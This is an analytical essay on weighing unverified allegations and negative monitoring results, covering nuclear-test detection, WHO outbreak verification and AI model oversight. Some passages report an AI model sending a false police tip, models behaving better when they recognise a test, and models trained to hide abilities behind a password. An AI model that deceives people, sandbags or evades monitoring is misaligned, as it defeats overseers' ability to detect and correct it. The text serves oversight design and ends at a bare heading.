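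In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US congressional committee.

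Anthropic was well placed to know because it could see the accounts, the internet addresses and the pattern of the questions. It said that industry partners had corroborated some of its findings. But it also competes with the three companies and has campaigned for tighter limits on chip sales to China, a policy the accusation supported. Outsiders could read its description of the evidence but not inspect the accounts.

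Governance bodies could examine the Chinese models, some of which are free to download, but such tests are weak. A model that calls itself Claude may have learned to do so from Claude's answers or from the many chatbot conversations posted online. An innocent company's model might well do the same, so the likelihood ratio is low. The training data would settle the matter, but only the accused companies have it. OpenAI's complaint counts as corroboration to the extent that it relies on OpenAI's own logs. A politician who repeats either accusation after a briefing from the company that made it adds no corroboration.

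Anthropic could show a sample of the account records to an independent body such as the British AI Security Institute, which could check whether the evidence links the accounts to the three companies without publishing any customer's data. Until a check like this is done, a regulator could reasonably believe that somebody copied Claude's answers on a large scale but be less sure who did it.

Accusations of chip smuggling vary much more in how far outsiders can check them. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. The smugglers had relabelled some of the chips with the name of a made-up company. Prosecutors had invoices, shipments and bank transfers, and the accused had admitted the facts in court.

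Two months later a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a new model on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite the export ban, and that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew. A satellite can photograph the building but not the chips inside, and the finished model does not reliably show which chips its developer used. The Texas case makes the story more plausible because it shows that smugglers can get such chips in quantity, but it is not evidence about DeepSeek.

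### Tips from machines

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic later found in its tests and internal use of its models. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little harm, but Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

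Nobody appears to have wanted the model to deceive the police, but a person who did want to mislead an oversight body could have a model write thousands of tips, each in a different style and with different details. Ten tips about the same laboratory would then seem to come from ten witnesses, even though they all came from one source. The public reporting channels in California and the EU accept information from strangers, so they could receive such tips.

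Demanding proof of identity would stop some fabricated reports, but it would also deter the employees anonymous channels are meant to protect. A safer approach is to give each anonymous source a private mailbox and ask for details the body can check, such as the name of an internal test, the date it ran or the hash of its results. A language model can generate such details, but it has no way to make them match the company's records.

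## When routine monitoring finds nothing

A report can pass every authenticity check and still conflict with the results of routine monitoring. A government may allege a secret nuclear explosion on a day when the seismic network listed none, or an engineer may say that a model that passed its safety tests can break into company networks. The accused party usually presents the clean result as proof of innocence. That result may be close to proof or almost worthless, depending on how likely the monitoring was to detect what was alleged.

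### The arithmetic of silence

Bayes' rule applies to silence as well as to reports. Let *d* be the chance that the system would catch the alleged event if it happened, and *f* the chance that it would signal such an event when nothing had happened. Then

*likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − d) / (1 − f)*

Suppose an official is 30% sure of an allegation after reading an outside report, which means odds of 30 to 70, and the monitoring system never gives false detections, so *f* is zero. If the system would catch 20% of such events, it would miss 80%, so the ratio for finding nothing is 0.8. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 24 to 70, or a probability of about 26%. If the system would catch 95% of such events, the ratio is 0.05 and the probability falls to about 2%.

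The value of *d* depends on the allegation as well as the system. A seismic network may detect nearly every explosion of 1,000 tonnes and hardly any of 10, so if an allegation doesn't specify the size, an official should assess large and small explosions separately. Suppose the 30% consists of 10% for a large explosion, which the network would detect 95% of the time, and 20% for a small one, which it would detect 5% of the time. If the network detects nothing, the probability of a large explosion falls from 10% to about 0.6%, while the probability of a small one rises slightly, from 20% to about 21%.

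### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It cannot enter into force until nine more countries ratify it, including China and the United States, which have both signed. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already runs 307 facilities that monitor tremors, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive traces. The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*).

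On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden its activities by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves that reach the surrounding rock. His speech, in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), gives no time or yield for the 2020 test.

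Robert Floyd replied the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). He said the network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. On the day of the alleged test, it had detected nothing "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and later analysis had not changed that finding.

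On 11 February, Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, cited Floyd's finding but left out the 500-tonne limit. He said the finding "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). His claim would be nearly right if the United States had alleged an undisguised explosion of 1,000 tonnes. But the network might have only a 5% chance of identifying a muffled explosion of a few hundred tonnes, in which case finding nothing would lower a 30% suspicion only to 29%.

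In October 2025 Floyd said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". But by April 2026, Rudaw reports, he was telling reporters that the organisation was "way less confident" of detecting explosions below 500 tonnes. If an oversight body overstates what its monitoring can detect, a guilty party can present the lack of a detection as stronger evidence of innocence than it is.

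### A small signal at 09:18

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Greenwich time. He placed it at Lop Nur, China's main nuclear test site, about 450 miles from the station (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Six days later he called it a "probable explosion" and said the signals indicated a single blast, unlike typical mining explosions (AP, *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*).

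In a second statement on 17 February, Floyd said that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time of the alleged test, and that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, asks why the first statement did not mention these events. One possible reason is that Floyd was then responding to reports of tests in the hundreds of tonnes that gave no specific time to check. The second statement is still more accurate, because an organisation that cannot determine the cause of two signals cannot say that neither was consistent with an explosion.

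A rough calculation shows how far below the limit these signals were. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, cite a formula for North Korea's test site:

*magnitude = 4.25 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in thousands of tonnes)*

The formula may not fit the rock at Lop Nur exactly, but applied there it gives 10 tonnes for a magnitude of 2.75 and a magnitude of about 4.0 for 500 tonnes. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) found that the CTBTO's reviewed list of events for the wider region is complete only above about magnitude 4.0, which fits Floyd's limit well.

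The 10-tonne figure assumes that the explosion was not muffled. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which estimated that muffling, known as decoupling, makes an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller in rock and up to 70 times smaller in salt. China's known tests at Lop Nur were in rock, so a muffled test that looked like 10 tonnes could have had a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes.

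*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, uses this range to argue that the explosion was probably nuclear, since permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. But the range is that high only if somebody muffled the explosion, which the argument is partly meant to establish. SWP also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing. A collapse would happen where the explosion did, but Floyd's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. The coordinates may be very inaccurate for such weak signals, so the distance is evidence against SWP's explanation but doesn't rule it out.

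NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, was more cautious and could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Liang reports that it found the same signal, and that the compressional waves, which push and pull the rock, were strong compared with the shear waves, which move it sideways. Explosions often produce this pattern, but earthquakes can too, particularly in the records of a single station. Earthquakes do occur in the area. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examined a much larger event close to the test site and found that its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of nuclear tests.

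Other kinds of evidence have not settled the matter either. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive for or against the claim. Osugi notes that nobody has announced detecting radioactive material, but this is also weak evidence, because a small explosion deep underground may release very little.

Whether the 09:18 signal corroborates the allegation depends partly on how the United States chose the time. Kitov searched three days of seismic records for weak events in a region roughly 750 kilometres across and found 20 between 06:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, when mines are busiest. That is about one every 80 minutes during those hours, so the chance that one would fall within a minute of any given moment in them is about one in 40. A signal at 09:18 would therefore be strong support if an intercepted message had named that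 time before anyone looked at the seismic records. But if analysts found the signal first and took the time from it, the match adds no support, and the main evidence left is the shape of the waves. The United States has not publicly shown which happened.

China could have made the evidence clearer. According to AP, Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* reports that the United States had also accused China in a 2020 report of blocking the CTBTO's access to data from its sensors. Keeping sensors away, like refusing an inspection, is weak evidence of guilt, but it lowers *d*, so a country that does it should get little credit when monitoring finds nothing. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that China has also denied the test without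 commenting on the signals.

The public evidence neither proves nor rules out a small nuclear test. The CTBTO cannot investigate further because on-site inspections and the procedure for asking China to explain will be available only once the treaty is in force.

### Searching again with the report in hand

Finding nothing is more informative when someone has searched for the specific thing alleged. Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish scientist, claimed in 2012 that radioactive traces pointed to two small nuclear tests in North Korea in April and May 2010. Seismic networks had reported nothing. De Geer did not treat this as a serious objection, citing an estimate that an explosion of up to about 50 tons could go undetected outside the country.

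Schaff and colleagues tested this estimate with a sensitive station in north-eastern China. They took the recorded waves from North Korea's 2006 and 2009 tests as templates and slid each one along the records for the five suspected days, calculating how closely they matched at each moment. A routine detector compares the energy in a short stretch of the record with the average over a longer one, so it misses signals that barely exceed the background noise. Template matching can find much weaker signals, provided the new explosion is close to an old one.

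The researchers found no match and concluded that no well-coupled explosion (one without muffling) above about a ton had occurred near the test site on those days. They could check the station's sensitivity directly against chemical explosions of one to two tons that scientists had set off in the region for a survey in 1998. The routine detector caught five of the ten examined. Elsewhere in North Korea, the researchers could rule out only larger explosions.

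Finding nothing is therefore strong evidence against an unmuffled 50-ton explosion at the known site. It is weaker evidence against a decoupled one, since reducing the seismic signal by a factor of 20 to 40 would make an explosion of 20 to 40 tons look like one of a single ton. It also applies only to the times that Schaff and colleagues searched. In 2015, Zhang and Wen reported a tiny event near the test site, about nine minutes after the end of the May period covered by that search, and called it a nuclear explosion of about three tons.

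In *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, Kim, Richards and colleagues compared the event's seismic waves with those of known earthquakes and explosions and found that it looked like a small earthquake. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence for the 12 May 2010 low-yield nuclear test* reaches the opposite conclusion, so specialists still disagree. The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* gives the verdict "not proven", which seems fair.

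Governments can also measure *d* by staging the kind of event they fear missing. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the explosion, in a tunnel, imitated a decoupled nuclear test. If the sensors miss a staged blast of known size, their failure to detect a similar real one is only weak evidence that none took place.

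### Declared material and undeclared material

The IAEA can draw two conclusions about a country, one covering its declared nuclear material and a broader one covering all its nuclear material. It bases both on finding no violation.

For declared material, inspectors can often calculate *d*. Suppose a store holds 100 drums and the operator has emptied five. An inspector who opens 45 drums at random has about a 95% chance of finding an empty one. But opening more drums does not improve the chance of finding a secret workshop.

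The broader conclusion therefore needs the wider search that the Additional Protocol allows. In 2024 the protocol was in force in 137 countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of them. For another 61 it could vouch only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. In a 2026 statement to the agency's board, the EU put the numbers at 75 and 63. A country can have the protocol in force, with no known violation, and still be waiting for the broader conclusion.

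Some countries with little nuclear material have an older agreement with the IAEA that suspends their duty to give it an initial report on all of that material. The IAEA acknowledges that this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible conclusion about these countries. If inspectors have found nothing wrong in such a country, that may be only because they have hardly looked.

### What an AI evaluation would have caught

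Standard evaluations of an AI model resemble the check on declared material. They can show how a particular version performed on particular tasks, but they are worse at showing that the model has no dangerous ability. An insider's report may well concern an ability that the standard tasks do not cover.

In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers repeatedly found that a model's results depend on elicitation, the work of getting it to show what it can do. A model that fails a task in one attempt may succeed with better tools, more time or extra training. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also hide an ability that a determined user could bring out.

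Suppose an engineer reports that a model on sale can break into a well-defended company network if it has specialist software and two days to work. The standard evaluation gives the model one hour and no such software. The regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that the evaluation includes suitable tasks, and a 25% chance that a model with this ability would succeed at them within those limits. Multiplying the two gives a detection chance, *d*, of 20%, so a clean result lowers a 30% suspicion only to 26%. If the regulator repeats the test with the software, two days and several attempts, *d* might rise to 80%, and another clean result would leave the suspicion at about 8%.

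Repeating the original test ten times would achieve much less. Ten runs would catch the ability 89% of the time if each had an independent 20% chance of success, but if the model fails because it lacks the necessary software, it will fail every time.

Some allegations concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. For example, an employee might say that a model switches off monitoring software when unsupervised. In the past two years, testers have found models that write, in their reasoning before answering, that a situation looks like a test. Some of these models behave better when they do. A thousand clean runs of a test that the model recognises may therefore reveal very little about how it behaves in ordinary use. Records of the model's real work are better evidence, although a company may be reluctant to hand them over.

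When the allegation concerns a version that exists only inside the company, *d* is zero for every evaluation of the public one.

Testers can estimate *d* by planting abilities in models and checking how often another team finds them. One research team can train models to hide an ability unless the user types a password, then ask a second team, which does not know the password, to look for it. If the second team finds the ability in 12 of 20 such models, its *d* is around 60%. If that team then finds nothing in a suspect model, a 30% suspicion would fall to about 15%. Planted abilities may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, so 60% is probably too high.

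### Counting chips

Monitoring computing power has similar limits. Suppose an advanced chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would occupy about 2,900 chips for 100 days. A run of 10^26 would need about 29,000. An installation of that size uses a great deal of electricity, so a regulator watching power supplies and chip sales would have a good chance of noticing it.

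A company could divide the same training run among 20 sites with about 1,450 chips each. Passing data between sites would slow the work, but each site would be harder to tell from an ordinary data centre. A company could also give an existing model a dangerous speciality with a little extra training. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the value of finding nothing, as evidence, can vary when the initial suspicion is 30%.

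| Allegation | Chance that monitoring would catch it | Suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|
| A run of 10^26 operations at one undeclared site | 90% | 4% |
| The same run divided among 20 sites | 30% | 23% |
| Extra training of an existing model on 100 chips | 1% | 30% |

A register based on legal sales will not include smuggled chips. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold on training operations gradually misses more of the models that matter.

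### What would count against the claim

This reasoning seems to let an accuser explain away any negative finding. The accuser can say that an undetected explosion was small or muffled, or that the tests a model passed were weak. Richards (2015) quotes De Geer's argument that, since no station had detected the May 2010 test, it "must therefore have been quite low-yield".

That step is valid only for someone who already accepts that there was a test. Everyone else should also respond to the silence by thinking a test less likely. With a 30% suspicion and a *d* of 20%, there is a 6% chance of a detection, which would raise the suspicion to 100%, and a 94% chance of silence, which would lower it to about 26%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, must equal the original 30%. An accuser who would have welcomed a detection as proof must therefore accept silence as some evidence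 against the claim, even if weak.

Accusers who fall back on alleging a smaller test can also make their accusation less serious. According to the National Academies report that Liang cites, tests between 100 and 1,000 tons can help a country improve its weapon designs, while smaller ones are useful mainly for safety checks and simple low-yield devices. A one-ton test would still break the treaty, but it would be a poor reason for a rival to resume full testing.

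Before anyone looks for evidence, the accuser should therefore say what observation would count against the claim. For the 2020 allegation, the United States could name the tunnel and the approximate yield. Kitov estimates that hiding an explosion of about 1,000 tonnes takes a cavity roughly 20 metres in radius. If the volume needed is proportional to the yield, a 300-tonne test would need a cavity of about 10,000 cubic metres, the volume of four Olympic swimming pools. Workers would have had to dig it before June 2020, so analysts could look for the excavated rock in older satellite images of the named tunnel. Finding none would weaken the allegation, though workers could have hidden the rock or used an existing cavity.

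A government that needs to protect a source could give such details to the oversight body in confidence. According to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, Yeaw said in February that he believed more information would follow, but it was not clear whether he expected the United States or others to provide it.

An AI insider can usually give precise details. An engineer who says that a model can break into networks should state the version, the settings, and roughly how often it succeeds. If the claimed success rate is 10%, there is only about a 0.5% chance that 50 independent attempts under those conditions would all fail. If they do, the engineer could still say that the testers used the wrong settings, but that would be a new claim, and the regulator should ask for the right settings before testing again. If the engineer cannot describe any result that would show the claim to be wrong, the regulator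 cannot test it and should keep the report on file until someone supplies more detail.

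## Asking the accused first: the World Health Organization's rule for unofficial outbreak reports

An oversight body that cannot test a report itself can still ask the accused party about it. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has the clearest written procedure for this, which it uses when it hears about a disease outbreak from anyone other than the government concerned. The procedure is part of the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries (WHO, *International Health Regulations*). The accused party is always a state, and it breaks the rules if it hides a serious outbreak or doesn't answer questions about one, but not by having an outbreak.

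### SARS and the limits of official notice

The first version of the regulations, from 1969, covered six diseases. By 1981 they covered only cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Governments were supposed to notify WHO of cases, and the rules gave WHO no formal way to use anyone else's reports.

A government that reported an outbreak could suffer heavy economic losses. When plague broke out in the Indian city of Surat in 1994, other countries cancelled flights and refused Indian goods, and common estimates put India's losses at around $2 billion. The prospect of such losses gave governments a strong reason to delay reporting in the hope that an outbreak would fade.

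Meanwhile, other sources of information were improving. In 1994 scientists founded ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, an email service on which specialists post and discuss reports of outbreaks. WHO set up a public health intelligence unit the same year, and the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a Canadian system that scans the news, followed in 1997, according to a chronology by Morgan (2025). WHO's members had asked for new regulations in 1995, but progress was slow until SARS, a previously unknown pneumonia, appeared in southern China in November 2002.

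The Canadian system picked up Chinese reports of a flu outbreak in Guangdong province that month. WHO asked China about flu in December but learned of nothing unusual. On 10 February 2003 a ProMED reader passed on a rumour from a teachers' chat room that hospitals in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, had closed and people were dying. The next day China reported 305 cases and five deaths, and it soon said the outbreak was coming under control. Later in February an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. China did not let a WHO team into Guangdong until April. SARS infected about 8,000 people and killed nearly 800.

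The chat-room rumour was exaggerated but right about the most important point, and officials answered it within a day because it was public. In May 2003 WHO's members asked its director-general to take unofficial reports into account. In 2005 they wrote the practice into new regulations, which took effect two years later.

### From a rumour to a formal question

Suppose a local newspaper reports a dozen unexplained deaths in a mining town. Article 9 of the regulations allows WHO to use the report, but WHO must first assess it by normal epidemiological methods, such as checking whether the symptoms and dates fit one disease. Before acting on the report, WHO must also consult the government and "attempt to obtain verification". WHO only has to attempt verification, so a government cannot block it by staying silent.

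WHO sends its question to an office that every country must keep reachable at all times. Under Article 10, the government has 24 hours to reply to the request or acknowledge it, and to provide whatever information it already has. It doesn't have to know the cause of the deaths by then. WHO must also offer to help assess the danger, which can include arranging for experts to visit. If the government declines the offer and the danger is great enough, WHO can tell other countries what it knows.

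Under Article 11, WHO sends other governments, in confidence, the information they need to protect themselves. It generally must withhold what a government has volunteered about its own outbreak until certain conditions apply, such as confirmed international spread. That restriction does not cover newspaper articles and other unofficial reports, so a government that comes forward first has more control over the information than one that waits for a newspaper to reveal the outbreak.

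The sources of unofficial reports get much less protection. WHO must make the information it receives available to member countries and may keep a source confidential only "where it is duly justified". This default works when the source is a newspaper article, but a nurse who reports deaths that her government is hiding would have to rely on the exception.

The regulations define "verification" as a state giving WHO information that confirms the status of an event on its territory (WHO, *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2024). This is an unusual use of the word, because the accused party verifies the report about itself. The arrangement is often reasonable, since a health ministry can telephone the hospital and WHO usually cannot. But the ministry's answer is not corroboration if the ministry has something to hide, and WHO cannot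 fine a country for answering late or falsely.

### How WHO finds a few outbreaks among 666,000 signals

Readers send reports to ProMED, and moderators with expertise in human, animal or plant disease decide which ones to post and add comments on how plausible they are. A post may simply be a request for more information.

WHO's main screening tool, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), automatically collects news articles and other public material and sorts them for analysts. More than 110 countries and about 30 organisations use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. EIOS reported in its newsletter that a new version with AI functions and more sources officially launched in October 2025.

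Hardly any of this material leads to action. In the week of 15 to 21 June 2026, WHO scanned about 666,000 raw signals, according to its *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026). Only 36, or about one in 18,500, passed the threshold for detailed assessment, and three of those repeated or updated others. The assessed signals included reports of an undiagnosed disease in Africa, a missing radioactive source in the Americas and a mass death of seals. Staff escalated 23 signals, and WHO verified four new events that week. Two weeks later, WHO scanned 672,000 signals, escalated eight and verified two events.

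The later stages are much less selective. In 2025, WHO assessed 472 events with possible international consequences and substantiated 396 of them, or 84% (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*). The intelligence services that sent Hans Blix's inspectors to sites in Iraq had a far worse record, but the figures measure different things. Outbreaks of measles and cholera are common, and "substantiated" means that an event took place, not that it threatened the world.

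WHO sent governments 255 requests for verification in 2025. Governments answered 61% within 24 hours, even though WHO could not punish them for ignoring a request. About 100 requests were answered late or not at all. Ramakrishnan complains that WHO did not publish what happened to these, and Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked WHO to explain the delays. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) had already noted delays in 2023.

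There is no comparable yearly figure for how many outbreaks WHO first hears about unofficially, but for years the agency estimated that more than 60% of initial reports came from unofficial sources. Emily Chan and colleagues analysed WHO's public outbreak notices from 1996 to 2009 and found that the timeliness of outbreak discovery improved by about 7% a year. They could not say how much of the improvement came from the internet and how much from better laboratories or the new regulations.

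People still have to read what the screening software selects. WHO's emergency workforce has shrunk by 23%, according to an oversight committee that Ramakrishnan cites, so the number of analysts may matter more than the number of signals.

### The first days of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019, two internal notices about patients with pneumonia of unknown cause leaked online from the health authority in Wuhan, a city in central China. ProMED posted a request for information within hours. On 31 December, WHO's office in China found a public statement on the Wuhan authority's website, and EIOS picked up the ProMED post. Both reports came from the same authority, so they were not independent, but a city government would rarely invent an outbreak in its own city.

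WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and repeated the request on 2 January, with an offer of help. China replied on 3 January that there were 44 patients. On 5 January WHO informed all member countries and published a notice. China took about twice as long to reply as the regulations allow, but the procedure produced an official answer within three days of the first signal, compared with more than two months in the SARS outbreak.

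The answer left out that Chinese laboratories had already read most of the virus's genome and that doctors in Wuhan suspected it was spreading between people. A team in Shanghai released the full genome on 11 January without official permission. On 14 January WHO repeated China's preliminary finding that there was no clear evidence of spread between people. China confirmed such spread on 20 January, the day a small WHO team began a short visit to Wuhan. Recordings that the Associated Press later obtained show WHO officials complaining in private about missing data while the agency praised China in public. The officials feared losing what access they had if they criticized China openly.

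A reassuring answer like China's is weak evidence. Suppose 95% of governments with a contained outbreak would say it was under control, and so would 70% of those with an uncontrolled one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, so the answer lowers a 30% probability of an uncontrolled outbreak only to 24%. WHO would have done better to publish China's statement with a plain warning that nobody outside the country had been able to check it.

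WHO's members asked for an independent review in May 2020. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the resulting Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Its *Second report on progress* (2021), based on hundreds of documents and almost 100 interviews, found "potential for early signs to have been acted on more rapidly", as quoted in Protothema's *Independent Panel says WHO and China failed to act fast* (2021). The report also called the alert system "slow, cumbersome and indecisive", according to The Quint's *WHO, China ‘Could Have Acted More Quickly’*.

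Much of the criticism concerned what people did after WHO had asked its question and received an answer. WHO's emergency committee first met on 22 January but did not agree to advise declaring an international emergency until 30 January. Terra Daily's *WHO, China could have acted faster on pandemic* reports that the panel could not see why the committee had met so late or failed to agree at once. The panel also thought that China could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January, and that every country with a likely case should have acted immediately, according to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*. Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB* reports that many governments did little until WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March.

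That was 71 days after the first signal, and an instant reply from China would have saved only three of those days. A complete reply could have saved more, because other countries would have had the genome and a warning about human-to-human spread one to two weeks earlier. But a government that ignored the emergency declaration of 30 January might also have ignored an earlier warning.

### What changed in September 2025

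*COVID-19* (2021), the final report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, recommended that WHO be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. In January 2022, the United States proposed removing WHO's duty to consult the government concerned before acting on an unofficial report. WHO's members accepted neither proposal. They also rejected an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an international emergency.

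The amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 did not change Article 9 or the 24-hour deadline. The main change to the procedure is in Article 10, which now says that WHO "should", rather than "may", share what it knows with other countries if a government declines its offer of help and the danger is great enough. WHO still has to judge the danger and take the government's views into account, so it can still hold back. But its officials can now cite the rule when a government objects, and a government that refuses help has more reason to expect WHO to tell other countries.

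Another amendment mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, which is what Wuhan had in December 2019. A new category, the pandemic emergency, adds a higher level of alarm but does not speed up the first question to the country concerned.

The amended text applied to 182 of the 196 countries when it took effect. Eleven had rejected it, including the United States, though several only needed time for parliamentary approval. The old wording, "may", still applies to those countries.

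### A first question for an AI company

WHO's procedure makes it easy to ask about a report before anyone knows whether it is true. An AI oversight body could do much the same. In the earlier example of a model that can plan attacks on water plants, a regulator could write privately to the company's 24-hour contact, name the model version, describe the university laboratory's result and ask what the company's own tests found.

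The letter should make clear that the regulator has reached no conclusion, because a question about a dangerous model can sound like an accusation of negligence. WHO has less of this problem, since a country with an outbreak has usually done nothing wrong. A formal EU request for information must warn of fines, so lawyers will probably draft the reply. An informal question about facts might reach an engineer who can answer it the same afternoon.

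WHO's deadline would also work well for AI because companies would have to do little to meet it. A company may need weeks to find out why a model behaves as it does, but it can acknowledge a letter and send existing test results within a day. Missing the deadline would be weak evidence of guilt. Governments miss WHO's deadline 39% of the time, mostly over ordinary outbreaks. If innocent companies were equally slow and 60% of guilty ones missed the deadline, a guilty company would be about 1.5 times as likely to miss it as an innocent one, and a missed deadline would raise a 10% probability of guilt to only 15%.

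The regulator should therefore say in advance what it will do if it gets no reply, and choose a step that is justified even at 15%. In the water example, repeating the experiment and warning the water companies would both qualify, and neither requires treating silence as a confession. The regulator should normally then take that step. Officials left to decide for themselves may keep postponing a warning that would annoy a company whose cooperation they need, much as WHO avoided criticising China.

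AI regulators could also copy the advantage that WHO's rules give to governments that come forward. They could promise to keep a company's report of a dangerous capability confidential for a fixed period, unless others need a warning sooner, but only if the company reports it before anyone asks or a newspaper finds out. The promise would have to exclude companies that deliberately concealed the capability. Otherwise, a company could hide it until just before a newspaper published the story and still claim confidentiality.

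### When asking first is dangerous

Governments find it hard to keep an epidemic secret for long because infected people travel. Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan on 13 January 2020, and the regulations tell countries to inform WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, when they find evidence of an outbreak elsewhere. But an AI model may leave no trace outside the company's laboratory until it causes harm, so a false answer from the company might go uncontradicted for months. Companies also have a legitimate reason to say little, since a full answer could reveal a valuable training method. The regulator would have to promise to keep the answer secure and may still get a narrow, carefully worded reply.

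Asking the company about a report also warns it, and it could then destroy evidence. On 1 January 2020 Wuhan closed the market where many of the first patients had worked and began disinfecting it, and on 3 January the national health authority ordered laboratories to hand over or destroy their samples. Both steps had a public health justification, but they made the origin of the virus harder to trace. Investigators could still look for antibodies in people's blood. The logs of an AI test may have no such substitute, and an employee can delete them in seconds or retrain the model to hide the capability.

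A regulator that suspects concealment should therefore secure evidence before or when it asks the company about the report. If the model is on sale, the regulator can first run its own tests and record the results. If the evidence is inside the company, the regulator can demand in its letter that the company preserve the relevant logs and model versions and supply hashes of them within 24 hours. A dishonest company could destroy the files before computing the hashes, but it would then have to explain the gap and persuade its engineers to keep quiet about it. For such cases in AI, the IAEA's Additional Protocol, with its exception for urgent visits, is a better precedent than WHO's duty to consult first.

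Asking the accused about a report can do the most harm to whistleblowers. Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease in a private chat group, had to sign a police reprimand on 3 January 2020. In 2012 Ali Mohamed Zaki, a virologist in Saudi Arabia, announced on ProMED that he had found the virus later called MERS, and he has said that he lost his job because of it. Removing a whistleblower's name from a report is often not enough to protect them. If five employees saw a failed safety test, the company can infer from a question about that test that one of the five probably talked.

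An AI governance body should reverse WHO's default and keep sources confidential unless there is a good reason to name them. It can make a source harder to identify by asking for the results of every safety test in the last three months, or by sending the same question to several companies, because far more people could then have prompted the question. This takes more staff time, and a company can hide the important result among hundreds of others. The body should show the whistleblower the draft question before sending it, because an outsider may not realise that only one team uses a particular phrase or file name. If every useful version of the question would identify the whistleblower, the body should look for another source first, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

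## Demanding access to a suspected site

If an accused party answers falsely or not at all, the oversight body needs to see the site the report describes. The IAEA needs a state's permission to inspect an undeclared site, and North Korea refused in 1993. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave their permission when they joined, so a single member that suspects another can start an inspection, and the others can hardly stop it. Under the treaty banning nuclear tests, most of the governing council would have to approve an inspection first.

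### Votes to stop and votes to start

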